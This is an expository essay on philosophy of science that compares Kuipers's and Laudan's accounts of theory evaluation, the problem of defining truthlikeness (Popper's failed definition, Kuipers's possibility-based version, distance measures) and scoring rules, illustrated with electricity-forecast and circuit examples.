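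Kuipers follows Popper in wanting scientists to test consequences that are very unlikely, or even impossible, in light of what they already know, partly because a less probable prediction confirms a hypothesis more strongly if it comes true. He measures how strongly evidence E confirms a hypothesis H by the ratio p(E|H)/p(E), where p(E) is the probability of E before the test and p(E|H) is its probability if H is true. When H implies E, p(E|H) is 1 and the ratio is 1/p(E). Such a prediction therefore doubles the probability of H if its prior probability was one half and it comes true, and multiplies it by 20 if its prior probability was one twentieth. No success can raise the probability of a theory that is already refuted, but risky tests can still confirm the hypothesis that the theory will outperform its rival.

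Under the Rule of Success, scientists should "eliminate X in favor of Y, at least for the time being" once repeated tests have "sufficiently confirmed" the comparative success hypothesis. Kuipers expects disagreement over how much confirmation is sufficient. After choosing Y, scientists can keep evaluating it by itself or try to invent a competitor that is at least as successful.

*From Instrumentalism to Constructive Realism* (Kuipers, 2000) defends the intuition of many scientists that the philosophical debate over instrumentalism and realism has almost no practical consequences. The Rule of Success fits that intuition because both sides can follow it. An instrumentalist can do so to get a better tool for deriving predictions, and a realist can do so because, as Kuipers argues, a theory closer to the truth will be at least as successful.

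The rule relies on induction, because accepting the comparative success hypothesis means inferring the results of future tests from those of past ones. Kuipers acknowledges that this is an inductive generalization. David Miller would reject it, because he holds that passing tests gives no reason to expect further success. But his objection applies equally to anyone who relies on a theory because nobody has refuted it yet. If the operator may not use a model's record to judge how it will perform, she has no better reason to trust an unrefuted model than a refuted one.

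### Laudan's problem-solving account

Kuipers presents his method as a free interpretation of the philosopher Larry Laudan's account in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Laudan thinks that science aims to solve problems, and that a theory solves an empirical problem if a description of the puzzling fact follows from the theory and the initial conditions, whether or not the theory is true. In *The Philosophy of Progress*, Laudan (1981) points out that scientists grant that Ptolemy's astronomy explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and that Newton's theory explained why the Earth is slightly flattened, although they now regard both theories as false. He adds that it would be circular to credit a theory with solutions only once we know that it is well founded, because we judge whether it is well founded partly by the problems it solves.

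According to Moser's (1991) summary in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, Laudan then measures a theory's effectiveness by the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, minus the number and importance of its anomalies and conceptual problems. Conceptual problems include inconsistency, vagueness and conflict with other well-founded theories. A change of theory is progress if the new theory is more effective than the old. For Kuipers, features such as simplicity matter mainly, and perhaps only, when two theories are equally successful. He does not weigh conceptual considerations against empirical ones, as Laudan does.

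Because Laudan counts problems, he can call a new theory better even if it loses some of the old theory's successes. He says historians have established that later theories do not usually keep all the explanatory successes of earlier ones. If so, Kuipers's definition will seldom apply to real changes of theory. Laudan's approach applies more widely, but only if there is a way to tell problems apart and weigh their importance. He acknowledged that his account still lacked clear criteria for this. Kuipers is wary of numerical measures of success because he expects them to involve arbitrary choices, and he would rather accept a rule that often gives no verdict.

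Kuipers and Laudan also disagree about what counts against a theory. For Kuipers, an individual problem is a case that contradicts the theory. For Laudan, an anomaly is a problem that a rival has solved and the theory has not, whether or not it contradicts the theory. Caamaño-Alegre's *Making Sense of Non-Refuting Anomalies* discusses some of Laudan's examples. Newton's mechanics is consistent with the fact that the planets all orbit in the same direction and in nearly the same plane, but does not explain it. Geologists who believed in fixed continents likewise could not explain why the continents fit together so neatly. Kuipers's table lists the decay of fast mesons as consistent with Lorentz's theory but not explained by it. Both accounts would count this case in favor of special relativity once it had explained the decay, Laudan's as an anomaly for Lorentz and Kuipers's as an extra success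 for relativity.

Kuipers's and Laudan's definitions give different results when a theory fails and no rival does better. On Kuipers's definition, the unexplained motion of Mercury that Leverrier found was a problem for Newton's theory as soon as astronomers accepted the measurements. On Laudan's, it became an anomaly only when another theory explained it. Caamaño-Alegre agrees with the philosopher Alan Musgrave, who used Mercury as a counterexample to Laudan. Forecasters have a practical reason to agree. Both of the operator's models missed year 6, so that year is not an anomaly for either on Laudan's definition, but she needs to know about it before she relies on either model.

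Weber and Van Dyck (2012), in *Rationally Evaluating Inconsistent Theories*, found that Kuipers's and Laudan's definitions also lead to different evaluations of inconsistent theories. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory implies every established law and every general claim that has a counterexample. On Kuipers's definitions, it therefore has all possible successes and all possible problems, and it ranks neither above nor below any consistent theory that has successes or problems to compare. On Laudan's definitions, it solves every empirical problem and so has no anomalies, so it always wins the empirical part of the comparison.

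Laudan was aware of the danger and told scientists to reject inconsistent theories until somebody removes the inconsistency. Weber and Van Dyck think this is too harsh, because an inconsistent theory might still solve many problems. They propose dividing a theory into parts and crediting it with a success only if the success follows from a consistent part that is compatible with each of the others. In their example, this reduces an inconsistent theory's successes from three to one.

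Their proposal is a useful correction because it shows that deriving a fact from a theory does not always earn the theory credit. But Kuipers's definition can deal with some worthless theories without this correction. The claim that planets move in ellipses and the Moon is made of cheese has every success of the claim about ellipses, but every sample of Moon rock is a problem for it. The claim about ellipses alone is therefore more successful. If the addition were untestable, the two theories would be equally successful, and simplicity would be the only reason to prefer the shorter one.

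Laudan also draws a distinction like Lichtenstein's, between accepting a theory and pursuing it. He thinks sixteenth-century astronomers had no good reason to accept the Copernican system but could reasonably work on it. As Moser explains, Laudan holds that it is always rational to pursue the research tradition that is improving fastest, even if another is currently more effective. The Rule of Success does not distinguish between accepting a theory and pursuing it.

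### Whether elimination slows progress

In place of the Rule of Elimination, Kuipers proposes a Principle of Improvement, which tells scientists to aim at a more successful theory and to apply the Rule of Success again each time they find one. He argues that elimination gets in the way of this:

- A refuted theory may pass further tests, which give it new successes that a better theory must keep.
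- It may also fail further tests, which reveal new problems that a better theory must overcome.
- Scientists who drop the theory at its first refutation will not run these tests.
- They will therefore know less about what a better theory has to achieve.
- So elimination can slow the search for one, at least while nobody has a better theory.

A refuted theory can still lead to useful experiments. In 1903 Trouton and Noble looked for a turning force that a charged capacitor should experience if it moves through a stationary ether, and found none. The result gave physicists another fact to account for, and both Lorentz's theory and special relativity agree with it. A strict falsificationist would have seen no point in deriving anything more from the ether theory without length contraction, because Michelson and Morley had refuted it 16 years earlier.

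Physicists have to derive their predictions from some theory, and until somebody invents a successor, the refuted theory may be the only one they can use to decide which experiments to do. This holds even if, as a falsificationist might argue, they would have done such experiments anyway to test whatever theory came next.

Elimination also discards improvements that are themselves refuted. Lorentz removed four of the six disagreements between his predecessor's theory and the facts in the table. This counts as progress under the Principle of Improvement but makes no difference under the Rule of Elimination. Kuipers says the same of the successive atomic models of Rutherford, Bohr and Sommerfeld, which he thinks one can rank by the general facts they account for.

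The strength of this argument depends on whether science usually advances through a series of improved but false theories. If the decisive advances come when somebody abandons the old framework, as Einstein abandoned the stationary ether, then years of work on improving a refuted theory may be wasted. A table comparing how well theories fit the facts cannot settle this, because it doesn't show how anyone arrived at them. Kuipers has shown that eliminating refuted theories could slow progress, but he has not measured how often it does.

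A harder worry to dismiss is that people who are allowed to keep a refuted theory will stop trying to replace it. Kuipers responds by distinguishing responsible dogmatism from pseudoscience. Responsible scientists first try to improve the theory while keeping its central principles, which Lakatos called the hard core. If that does not work, they change the hard core but keep the vocabulary. If that also fails, they look for a different research programme. Pseudoscientists usually do not try even the first of these steps.

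This advice covers what scientists should do when a strategy fails, but not how long they should try before admitting that it has failed. A defender of the household model could spend ten years adjusting it and claim every year that she had almost fixed it. The Rule of Elimination sets an earlier deadline, although she can find ways to postpone that too.

The evidence about how scientists respond to anomalies is mixed. *Progress and Its Problems* was followed by studies of real cases. According to *Anomaly, Paradox and Progress*, Laudan and his colleagues reported that scientists who run into problems with a theory neither ignore them nor abandon the theory immediately. They typically look for an explanation that is more than makeshift, and are likely to give up the theory if they cannot find one. This is roughly what Kuipers recommends. But Caamaño-Alegre cites work by the psychologists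 Chinn and Brewer, who found that scientists and children respond to anomalies in similar ways. They may ignore the data, reject them, exclude them as irrelevant, set them aside for later, reinterpret them to suit the theory, make peripheral changes to the theory, or replace it. Only the last two responses change the theory, so complacency is a real possibility.

The Rule of Success puts some pressure on a theory's defenders, because they must give the theory up if somebody produces a more successful rival. This pressure is weak when there are no rivals, so Kuipers also needs his other instructions, to keep looking for counterexamples and to aim at something better. He has no sanction against people who disregard those instructions.

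Kuipers also insists that reducing the role of falsification is no reason to give up falsifiability, since nobody can draw up an evaluation report for a theory that has no testable consequences. He sees evaluation as a precise version of sophisticated falsificationism, and the list of general successes records the part of a refuted theory's content that has survived testing. The operator's six-year record of misses and successes plays the same role. To be more successful than the trend model, a third model must be right in years 1, 2, 4 and 5 and in at least one of years 3 and 6.

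## Whether the more successful of two false theories is closer to the truth

A realist who follows the Rule of Success needs a reason to think that the more successful theory is closer to the truth. Cevolani and Tambolo (2023), in *Empirical Success, Closeness to Evidence, and Approximation to the Truth*, recall that Laudan challenged realists in 1981 to justify two inferences, the "Downward Path" from approximate truth to success and the "Upward Path" from success to probable approximate truth.

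Both paths presuppose that a false theory can be close to the truth. This seems obvious in simple cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) points out that, since the solar system has eight planets, the claim that it has nine is closer to the truth than the claim that it has nine billion. Truthlikeness is closeness to the whole truth, which is all the truths about a subject that can be stated in a given vocabulary. Truthlikeness differs from probability. "There are eight planets or there are not" is certainly true, but it is too uninformative to be close to the whole truth. Newton's theory has no chance of being exactly true, yet it seems much closer to the whole truth.

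### Popper's definition and why it failed

In 1963 Popper proposed to compare theories by their consequences, that is, by all the statements that follow from them. On his definition, theory B is closer to the truth than theory A if all of the following hold:

- Every true consequence of A is also a consequence of B.
- Every false consequence of B is also a consequence of A.
- B has a true consequence that A lacks, or A has a false consequence that B lacks.

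The definition sensibly ranks the more informative of two true theories as closer to the truth. But in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that it never ranks one false theory above another. Oddie (1986) notes in *Popper on Truthlikeness* that Carl Hempel had proved a slightly narrower result in 1970 but did not publish it.

Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Forecast A is "cold, dry and still", and forecast B is "cold, rainy and windy". B seems closer to the truth because it contains one error and A contains three. But on Popper's definition, B can be closer only if it adds a truth or drops a falsehood, and Oddie and Cevolani (2022) show in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* that either change violates one of the definition's other conditions.

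Suppose B has a true consequence t that A lacks. Since B is false, it also has a false consequence f.

- "t and f" is false, because f is false.
- B implies "t and f", because it implies both parts.
- A does not imply "t and f", because it does not imply t.
- So B has a false consequence that A lacks.

In the example, t could be "it is rainy" and f could be "it is cold". Forecast B then has the false consequence "it is rainy and cold", which does not follow from forecast A.

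Now suppose A has a false consequence f that B lacks. B still has some false consequence g.

- "If g then f" is true, because in standard logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false.
- A implies "if g then f", because it implies f.
- B does not imply "if g then f", because B implies g and would then imply f as well.
- So A has a true consequence that B lacks.

In the example, "if it is cold then it is dry" is true because it isn't cold. This conditional follows from forecast A but not from forecast B.

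The proof refutes Popper's definition but does less damage to the idea behind it. "It is rainy and cold" is hardly a new mistake, since it only joins a truth to an error the forecast already contained. One remedy is therefore to count only some consequences, and Cevolani and Festa (2018), in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, describe a version that counts only claims about single features, such as "rainy" or "not windy". Forecast B then has two truths and one falsehood, and forecast A has three falsehoods. This version gives no credit for "hot or rainy", which is true and somewhat informative but doesn't settle any single feature.

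### Theories as sets of possibilities

Kuipers compares theories by the possibilities they allow. Kuipers (2016), in *Models, postulates, and generalized nomic truth approximation*, illustrates this with an electric circuit that has four switches and a bulb, but two switches are enough here. One can describe eight states of such a circuit. If the bulb lights exactly when both switches are on, only four of them are physically possible. Kuipers is interested in the truth about which states are possible, not in which state the circuit is in now.

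A theory admits a state if the state is consistent with it. Consider three false theories of the circuit:

- X: the bulb lights exactly when the first switch is on and the second is off.
- Y: the bulb never lights.
- Z: the bulb never lights, and the second switch cannot be on while the first is off.

| State | First switch | Second switch | Bulb | Physically possible? | Admitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
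| 1 | on | off | lit | no | X |
| 2 | on | on | dark | no | X, Y, Z |
| 3 | off | off | dark | yes | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | off | on | dark | yes | X, Y |
| 5 | on | off | dark | yes | Y, Z |
| 6 | on | on | lit | yes | none |
| 7 | off | off | lit | no | none |
| 8 | off | on | lit | no | none |

The truth is the set T = {3, 4, 5, 6}, and the theories are X = {1, 2, 3, 4}, Y = {2, 3, 4, 5} and Z = {2, 3, 5}. On Kuipers's definition, Y is at least as close to the truth as X if both of these hold:

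- Y admits every possible state that X admits.
- X admits every impossible state that Y admits.

Y is closer to the truth than X if, in addition, it admits a possible state that X excludes or excludes an impossible state that X admits. Here Y admits the possible states 3, 4 and 5, while X admits only 3 and 4. Y admits only one impossible state, 2, while X admits 1 and 2. Y is therefore closer to the truth, although both theories are false because they exclude the possible state 6.

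Kuipers shows that his definition keeps half of Popper's, since the closer theory must still have every true general consequence of the other, but it changes which false consequences count against a theory. By Popper's definition, Y cannot be closer than X because "the bulb never lights" is a false consequence of Y and not of X. Kuipers counts a false consequence against a theory only if every state it rules out is possible. He therefore does not count this one, which rules out the impossible states 1, 7 and 8 as well as the possible state 6. He does count "the bulb is dark when both switches are on", which rules out only state 6, but this follows from X as well as from Y, so it does not prevent Y from being closer.

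### The Success Theorem

Suppose experimenters have tried three of the four switch settings. The bulb stayed dark with both switches off and with only the first on, and it lit with both on. They have realised the set of states R = {3, 5, 6}. They generalise that the bulb stays dark unless both switches are on. This law allows the set of states S = {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, which includes state 2 because the law doesn't require the bulb to light when both switches are on.

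A theory's individual problems are the states in R that it excludes. Its general successes are the established laws that follow from it, including weaker laws that follow from S. States 5 and 6 are problems for X, but only state 6 is a problem for Y. Y implies the experimenters' law, while X implies only the weaker law that the bulb is dark whenever the first switch is off. Y is therefore more successful than X, even though state 6 refutes Y.

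Kuipers's Success Theorem shows that this is no coincidence. It assumes that the data are correct, which means that every state in R is possible and that every possible state is in S. If Y is at least as close to the truth as X, then Y is also at least as successful. The proof for problems is:

- Take any problem for Y, which is a state in R that Y excludes.
- The state is possible, because the data are correct.
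- If X admitted it, Y would admit it too, because Y admits every possible state that X admits.
- So X excludes it, and it is a problem for X as well.

The proof for successes is:

- Take any established law that follows from X, and any state that Y admits.
- If the state is possible, it obeys the law, because the data are correct.
- If the state is impossible, X admits it too, so it obeys the law because the law follows from X.
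- So every state that Y admits obeys the law, which means that the law also follows from Y.

The theorem gives realists a Downward Path, and it holds for any amount of correct evidence. It also holds when both theories are false, so the closer theory keeps its ranking even after it is refuted. However, the result follows almost directly from the definitions. Closeness to the truth compares two theories on all states, and success compares them in the same way on the states that experimenters have dealt with so far. The theorem does not show that Kuipers's definition captures everything people mean by "closer to the truth".

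### What a lead shows about truth

The Upward Path is harder to justify. Theory Z has the same record as Y so far, since its only problem is state 6 and it entails the experimenters' law. Z is therefore more successful than X. But Z is not closer to the truth, because it excludes state 4, which is possible and which X admits. Once somebody turns on the second switch alone, state 4 becomes a problem for Z but not for X. State 5 is still a problem for X alone, so neither theory is then more successful than the other.

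Kuipers concludes that, if the data are correct, a theory that leads its rival may be closer to the truth, which would explain its lead. It cannot be further from the truth, because the rival would then be at least as successful. It may also be neither closer nor further, like Z compared with X. Kuipers suggests that its lead may then come from a biased choice of experiments. In the circuit, nobody had tried the one setting on which Z does worse than X.

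The more successful theory cannot be further from the truth than its rival, but this guarantee is weak. A theory is further away in this sense only if its rival does at least as well on every state. A single state on which the more successful theory does better would therefore stop it from counting as further away, even if it were wrong about a thousand untested states that its rival gets right.

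Kuipers strengthens the Upward Path with his Forward Theorem. If Y is not at least as close to the truth as X, there must be a possible state that only X admits or an impossible state that only Y admits. Experimenters can realise the possible state, which gives Y an extra problem, or establish a law that rules out the impossible one, which gives X an extra success. Sufficiently thorough testing will therefore end any lead Y has over X. Kuipers infers that the longer a lead survives varied experiments, the more plausible it becomes that the leading theory is closer to the truth. He treats this as an inference to the best explanation, which scientists should withdraw if they find a better explanation.

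A rough calculation shows how much a lead might raise the chance that a theory is closer to the truth than its rival. Suppose every set of the eight states is equally likely to be a theory's content. Before any experiments, the chance that one given theory is closer to the truth than another is about 10%. The experimenters' data leave only states 2 and 4 untested. The leader has a three-quarters chance of doing at least as well as its rival on each of these, so the chance that it is closer to the truth is (3/4)<sup>2</sup>, or about 56%. With 20 untested states, the chance would be only about 0.3%. Real theories are not random sets of states, and a theory that does well in one case often does well in similar ones. But to rely on this, the realist needs a reason to think the untested cases resemble the tested ones, and the Success Theorem doesn't provide one.

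### When the data are wrong or incomplete

In his 2005 paper Kuipers described the correct-data assumption as strong but plausible. In 2016 he called it "very substantial", especially for laws. Experimenters can show that a state is possible by producing it, but they have to infer that a state is impossible from failed attempts or from a wider pattern. In the example, before anyone had tried turning on only the second switch, they accepted that the bulb never lights in that setting.

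One misreading can reverse the ranking. Suppose an experimenter mistakenly recorded that the bulb was lit when only the first switch was on. The realised states now appear to be 1, 3 and 6, and the strongest law that the experimenters can reasonably accept is that the bulb is dark when the first switch is off. This law follows from both X and Y. But state 6 is the only problem for X, while states 1 and 6 are both problems for Y. X now appears more successful, although Y is still closer to the truth.

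A hasty generalisation can do the same. Suppose the experimenters try only two settings, find the bulb dark with both switches off and lit with both on, and conclude that the first switch alone controls it. State 6 is the only problem for either theory. But the supposed law implies that the bulb lights when only the first switch is on. X implies this too, so a false prediction counts as a "success" for X.

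The Duhem problem therefore arises again when people compare theories. If the leading theory runs into a problem that its rival lacks, either the leading theory is not closer to the truth or the record is wrong. A faulty meter could mislead the grid operator about which of her models is closer to the truth, just as faulty measurements could mislead people who compare forecasts of AI capability.

Correct data can also mislead if the theories are about things nobody can observe. Suppose the second switch is inside a sealed box. With the first switch on, observers sometimes see a lit bulb and sometimes a dark one. X is consistent with both observations, but only because it admits states 1 and 2, neither of which is possible. Y is not consistent with a lit bulb. X therefore has no observed problems and Y has one, although Y is closer to the truth about the whole circuit. Kuipers allows for such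 cases with an exception to the Success Theorem. A closer theory still explains every established observational law that its rival explains, but may have an extra counterexample where the rival was "lucky".

### Near misses and wide misses

Kuipers's basic definition does not consider how far a theory's values are from the true one. Suppose the town's actual consumption, 176 gigawatt-hours, was the only possible value. The operator's trend model and household model both exclude it, and each admits wrong values that the other excludes, so by this definition neither is closer to the truth. The definition also cannot rank the false claim that the solar system has nine planets above the false claim that it has nine billion.

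It also implies, oddly, that a theory that admits nothing possible always gets closer to the truth by excluding more. The household model would improve if the operator narrowed its range from 90–110 to 90–91, even though that would discard its best values. Philosophers call this the child's play objection, because the definition makes improving a false theory so easy. The objection also applies to a definition that Popper was tempted to fall back on, which compared only true consequences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the claim that there are nine planets made of green cheese would then be closer to the truth than the claim that there are nine planets.

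Tichý and the philosopher Risto Hilpinen developed a different approach, which starts from the distance between possibilities. In the weather example, a possibility's distance from the truth can be the number of features it gets wrong. Most claims allow several possibilities, so the approach also needs a way to combine their distances. Tichý and Oddie take the average. Ilkka Niiniluoto combines the smallest distance with the sum of all the distances, which is lower for more informative claims. In the table, the true weather is hot, rainy and windy, and the min-sum column is the average of Niiniluoto's two numbers. Lower values mean that a claim is closer to the truth.

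| Claim | Average distance | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hot, rainy and still | 1 | 1 |
| Hot and dry | 1.5 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold and dry | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 3 |

Both measures rank some false theories above others, but they disagree about "cold and dry" and "cold, dry and still". Adding the third error worsens the average score, yet it improves the min-sum score because the longer claim is more informative. That improvement seems wrong. But the average also places "hot or dry" farther from the truth (1.5) than the weaker claim "hot, dry or windy" (about 1.4), although both are true and one might expect the more informative claim to be closer to the whole truth.

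There is no agreed way to choose between the measures. The average has some support, because Cevolani and Festa found that it ranks claims in the same order as their own measure, which they built from the true and false information a claim provides. The choice does not always matter, however. The operator's two ranges are equally wide, and the trend model's range is nearer to 176 throughout, so both measures rank it closer to the truth.

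The operator can calculate a forecast's distance from the true value only after she learns that value. Beforehand, she can estimate it by multiplying the forecast's distance from each possible value by that value's probability and adding the results. If she gives consumption next year a 60% chance of being 190 and a 40% chance of being 160, a forecast of 180 has an expected distance of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, and a forecast of 150 has one of 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28. Niiniluoto proposed estimating truthlikeness in this way. His method partly answers the complaint that truthlikeness is useless to anyone who doesn't know the truth, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

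Kuipers has revised his definition several times. He originally treated a theory as an attempt to draw the exact boundary between what is possible and what is not. He dropped this requirement in 2016 because scientists who are still developing a theory seldom claim that much. In the revised version, a theory has models, which represent things proposed as possible, and postulates, which rule other things out. For example, someone could claim that state 3 of the circuit is possible and that the bulb never lights with the first switch off, without taking a position on the remaining states. Kuipers compares theories on both kinds of claim and extends the Success Theorem to cover them.

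*Refined Nomic Truth Approximation by Revising Models and Postulates* (Kuipers 2018) then takes up the child's play objection and offers a refined version with its own success theorem. The refined version is meant for comparing models such as the ideal gas model, which ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them, and the van der Waals model, which allows for both. Both models are inexact, so a useful comparison has to consider how closely each describes real gases. In another paper, Kuipers defines three measures based on both distance and size and compares them with Niiniluoto's and with the average.

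### Whether the ranking depends on the language

David Miller's main objection to likeness measures is that they depend on the language in which one counts errors. Call the weather "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. One can describe all eight kinds of weather by whether they are hot, minnesotan and arizonan. Hot, rainy and windy weather is then hot, minnesotan and arizonan. Translating the false forecasts reverses their order:

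| Forecast | Errors about hot, rainy, windy | Errors about hot, minnesotan, arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 1 |

Logic doesn't favour either vocabulary, though the new words may seem artificial because their definitions combine ordinary ones. Someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as either hot and minnesotan or cold and not minnesotan.

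The same thing can happen with ordinary quantities. Suppose winter electricity costs twice as much as summer electricity, and the operator has two forecasts for each season. The unit in the cost column is the price of one gigawatt-hour in summer.

| | Summer use | Winter use | Total use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 80 | 96 | 176 | 272 |
| Forecast A | 95 | 86 | 181 | 267 |
| Forecast B | 85 | 101 | 186 | 287 |

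Forecast B is more accurate for both seasons, but forecast A is more accurate for both total use and cost. Both pairs of numbers contain the same information, since anyone who knows the total and the cost can work out the use in each season. Without some reason to prefer one pair, there is no answer to which forecast is closer to the truth.

Some philosophers reply that some properties are more fundamental than others, and that we should count errors about the fundamental ones. Rain may be a genuine feature of the world in a way that being minnesotan is not. This is plausible for the weather, but hard to apply where nobody knows which properties are fundamental. Suppose we learn only that it is rainy. If rain is one of the properties that count, "cold, rainy and windy" must be closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", since the two forecasts differ in nothing else. If being minnesotan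 counts instead, we can't be sure which forecast is closer. We could look for evidence about which properties are fundamental, for example by asking which enter into causal relations, but we would have to settle that before ranking any theories. The reply doesn't help with the operator's forecasts either, because total use is no less real than use in winter.

Tichý replied that the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities. In the ordinary vocabulary, "hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" differ in only one feature, but their supposed translations differ in three. If how close a possibility is to others is part of what defines it, the translations fail and there is no contradiction. But then two groups of forecasters could make forecasts of the same weather that seem equivalent, with one group close to the truth and the other far from it. A realist who wants to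 say that science is making progress would still need a reason to prefer one of the vocabularies.

Kuipers's basic definition avoids this reversal because it depends only on which possibilities a theory admits, and renaming them does not change that. However, it still depends on which distinctions the vocabulary can express, and Kuipers accepts that the truth is always relative to a subject and a vocabulary. If the circuit's vocabulary has no term for the second switch, theory X admits exactly the combinations of first switch and bulb that can occur, so X is the whole truth and Y is false. Renaming is harmless only because the basic definition ignores distance. Once Kuipers adds similarity to deal with near misses, he too needs to say which similarities count.

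Others doubt that anyone needs a formal definition. Johansson (2016), in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, quotes Popper, who admitted in 1982 that his definition had failed but thought one could talk sensibly about closeness to the truth without it. Johansson compares truthlikeness to wealth. People could tell that one country was richer than another before economists measured national income, and they can still debate whether income is the best measure. This argument is a good defence of saying that Newton's theory is closer to the truth than Kepler's laws. It is less useful when two theories each do better in some respects. Also, without a definition, no result like the Success Theorem connects closeness with success.

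The operator can choose which quantities to compare based on what she needs to know. If she has to buy the whole year's electricity within a budget, errors in the total and the cost matter most, and forecast A is better. If she has to reserve capacity for each season separately, forecast B is better. This gives her a reason to prefer one forecast for a particular purpose, but it does not show that the forecast is closer to the truth.

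## Mixed records and the choice of a score

The Rule of Success favours a model only if it does at least as well as its rival in every case, so unlike most statistical comparisons, it becomes less decisive as evidence accumulates. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that only the grid operator's trend model misses and a 20% chance that only her household model misses. The trend model is better on average, but a single year in which it alone misses prevents the rule from favouring it. If the years are independent, the chance that the rule favours either model is about 56% after six years, 13% after 20 and 0.5% after 50.

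### Divided success and lost successes

When success is divided, Kuipers advises scientists to keep evaluating all the theories and to follow his Principle of Dialectics by aiming at a "success preserving synthesis" of two of them. In his table of theories about light, for example, Lorentz's theory agrees with the aberration of starlight but not with the Kennedy-Thorndike experiment, while the reverse is true of the theory of an ether attached to matter. A synthesis would have to agree with both, as special relativity does.

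The operator could try something similar if the household model did better in years when a new estate opened and the trend model did better in other years. She could use the household model to forecast demand from new homes and the trend model to forecast the rest. Averaging the two forecasts would not be a synthesis in Kuipers's sense, because the average can be wrong in a year that one of the models got right.

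Kuipers argues that a strict definition of success is therefore useful even when it doesn't settle which model is more successful, because it presents scientists with a clear challenge. This is good advice for research, but a synthesis may take years to find, and the operator has to choose a forecast before then.

Kuipers also relaxes the definition for one kind of divided success. Historians speak of Kuhn loss, after Thomas Kuhn, when a new theory fails to explain something that the old one explained. Descartes, for example, thought that a whirlpool of fine matter carried the planets around the Sun, which explained why they all move in the same direction. Newton's theory is consistent with this but does not explain it. However, some comets move in the opposite direction, which conflicts with Descartes's theory but not with Newton's.

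Kuipers would treat the lost explanation as a minor disadvantage, because scientists may recover it by adding a hypothesis. Kant and Laplace later proposed that the planets formed from a single rotating cloud, which lets Newton's theory explain why they orbit in the same direction. Kuipers therefore calls a new theory "almost more successful" if its only disadvantages are facts that the old theory explained and the new one is consistent with but doesn't explain. The new theory must also either avoid some of the old theory's conflicts with the facts or explain considerably more new facts than it loses. In his table of theories about light, no pair meets this definition without also meeting the stricter one, so even the relaxed version often fails to rank two theories.

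### Kuipers's weights

One can decide the remaining cases by giving each result a weight. Kuipers suggests the following points for two theories, Y and X, with Y's points first in each cell.

| | X disagrees with the fact | X is neutral | X agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y disagrees | −1, −1 | −3, +3 | −4, +4 |
| Y is neutral | +3, −3 | 0, 0 | −2, +2 |
| Y agrees | +4, −4 | +2, −2 | +1, +1 |

With these weights, Lorentz's theory comes second to special relativity and well ahead of the other five. The weights also preserve every ranking that the strict definition gives for these theories. Scientists could refine the result by giving important facts more weight.

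However, some of the new rankings depend on the weights. The ballistic emission theory scores 3, and the stationary ether theory without contraction scores −3. If each theory instead gets 2 points for every agreement and loses 1 for every disagreement, the ether theory leads 4 to 2. The experiments don't determine how many agreements should compensate for a disagreement.

Kuipers's weights can also fail to produce a ranking at all. Consider three imaginary theories, with A for agreement, N for neutral and D for disagreement:

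| | Theory U | Theory V | Theory W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | A | N | D |
| Fact 2 | N | D | A |
| Fact 3 | D | A | N |

Theory U scores 2 + 3 − 4 = 1 against V, so it wins. By the same calculation, V beats W and W beats U. This cycle occurs because moving from disagreement to neutral is worth 3 points and moving from neutral to agreement is worth 2, but moving directly from disagreement to agreement is worth only 4.

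Kuipers himself is wary of such measures, mainly because they need numerical distances between models, which he considers very unrealistic in most sciences.

### Inconsistent theories

Under Kuipers's definitions, an inconsistent theory has every success and every problem, so its record is as mixed as possible. Weber and Van Dyck would instead credit successes to parts of such a theory, and they compared three ways to do this.

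Suppose the operator has established that consumption jumps in years when a new estate opens, jumps in cold years without a new estate, and does not jump in mild years without one. A colleague's theory has three parts:

- If a new estate opens, consumption jumps.
- If no estate opens and the winter is cold, consumption jumps.
- If no estate opens, consumption does not jump.

The last two parts contradict each other in any cold year without a new estate. If a law counts as a success whenever it follows from a consistent part of the theory, the theory gets credit for all three of the operator's laws, as if there were no contradiction. If the whole theory must be consistent, it gets credit for none, even though what it implies about new estates is correct. Weber and Van Dyck prefer a definition that also requires the consistent part to be compatible with each of the others. Under this definition,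 the theory gets credit only for the law about new estates.

They also count a law with a counterexample as a problem only if it follows from a consistent part of the theory. The colleague's theory has such a problem, because its last part conflicts with every cold year in which consumption jumped without a new estate. Deleting that part would remove the problem and add a success. The repair therefore makes inconsistent theories comparable with consistent ones, but an inconsistent theory and a consistent one can still have divided success, as two consistent theories can.

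### Scoring rules

Kuipers's worry about distances is less serious for forecasts of a quantity, because forecasts and outcomes are both numbers. Forecasters can therefore use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. They average each model's scores over the same cases and choose the model with the best average. A bad year no longer prevents a choice between the models, because good years can make up for it.

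If the forecast is x and the outcome is y, the absolute error is |x − y| and the squared error is (x − y)². Lower is better for both. The middle of the trend model's range was 150 gigawatt-hours and the town used 176, so its absolute error was 26 and its squared error was 676. The middle of the household model's range was 100, so its absolute error was 76 and its squared error was 5,776.

When a forecast consists of probabilities, one can use the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The score is 0 if that probability was 1, negative if it was lower, and minus infinity if it was 0. In this last case, the log score leads to the same verdict as falsificationism, because no success elsewhere can make up for a model's having ruled out something that then happened.

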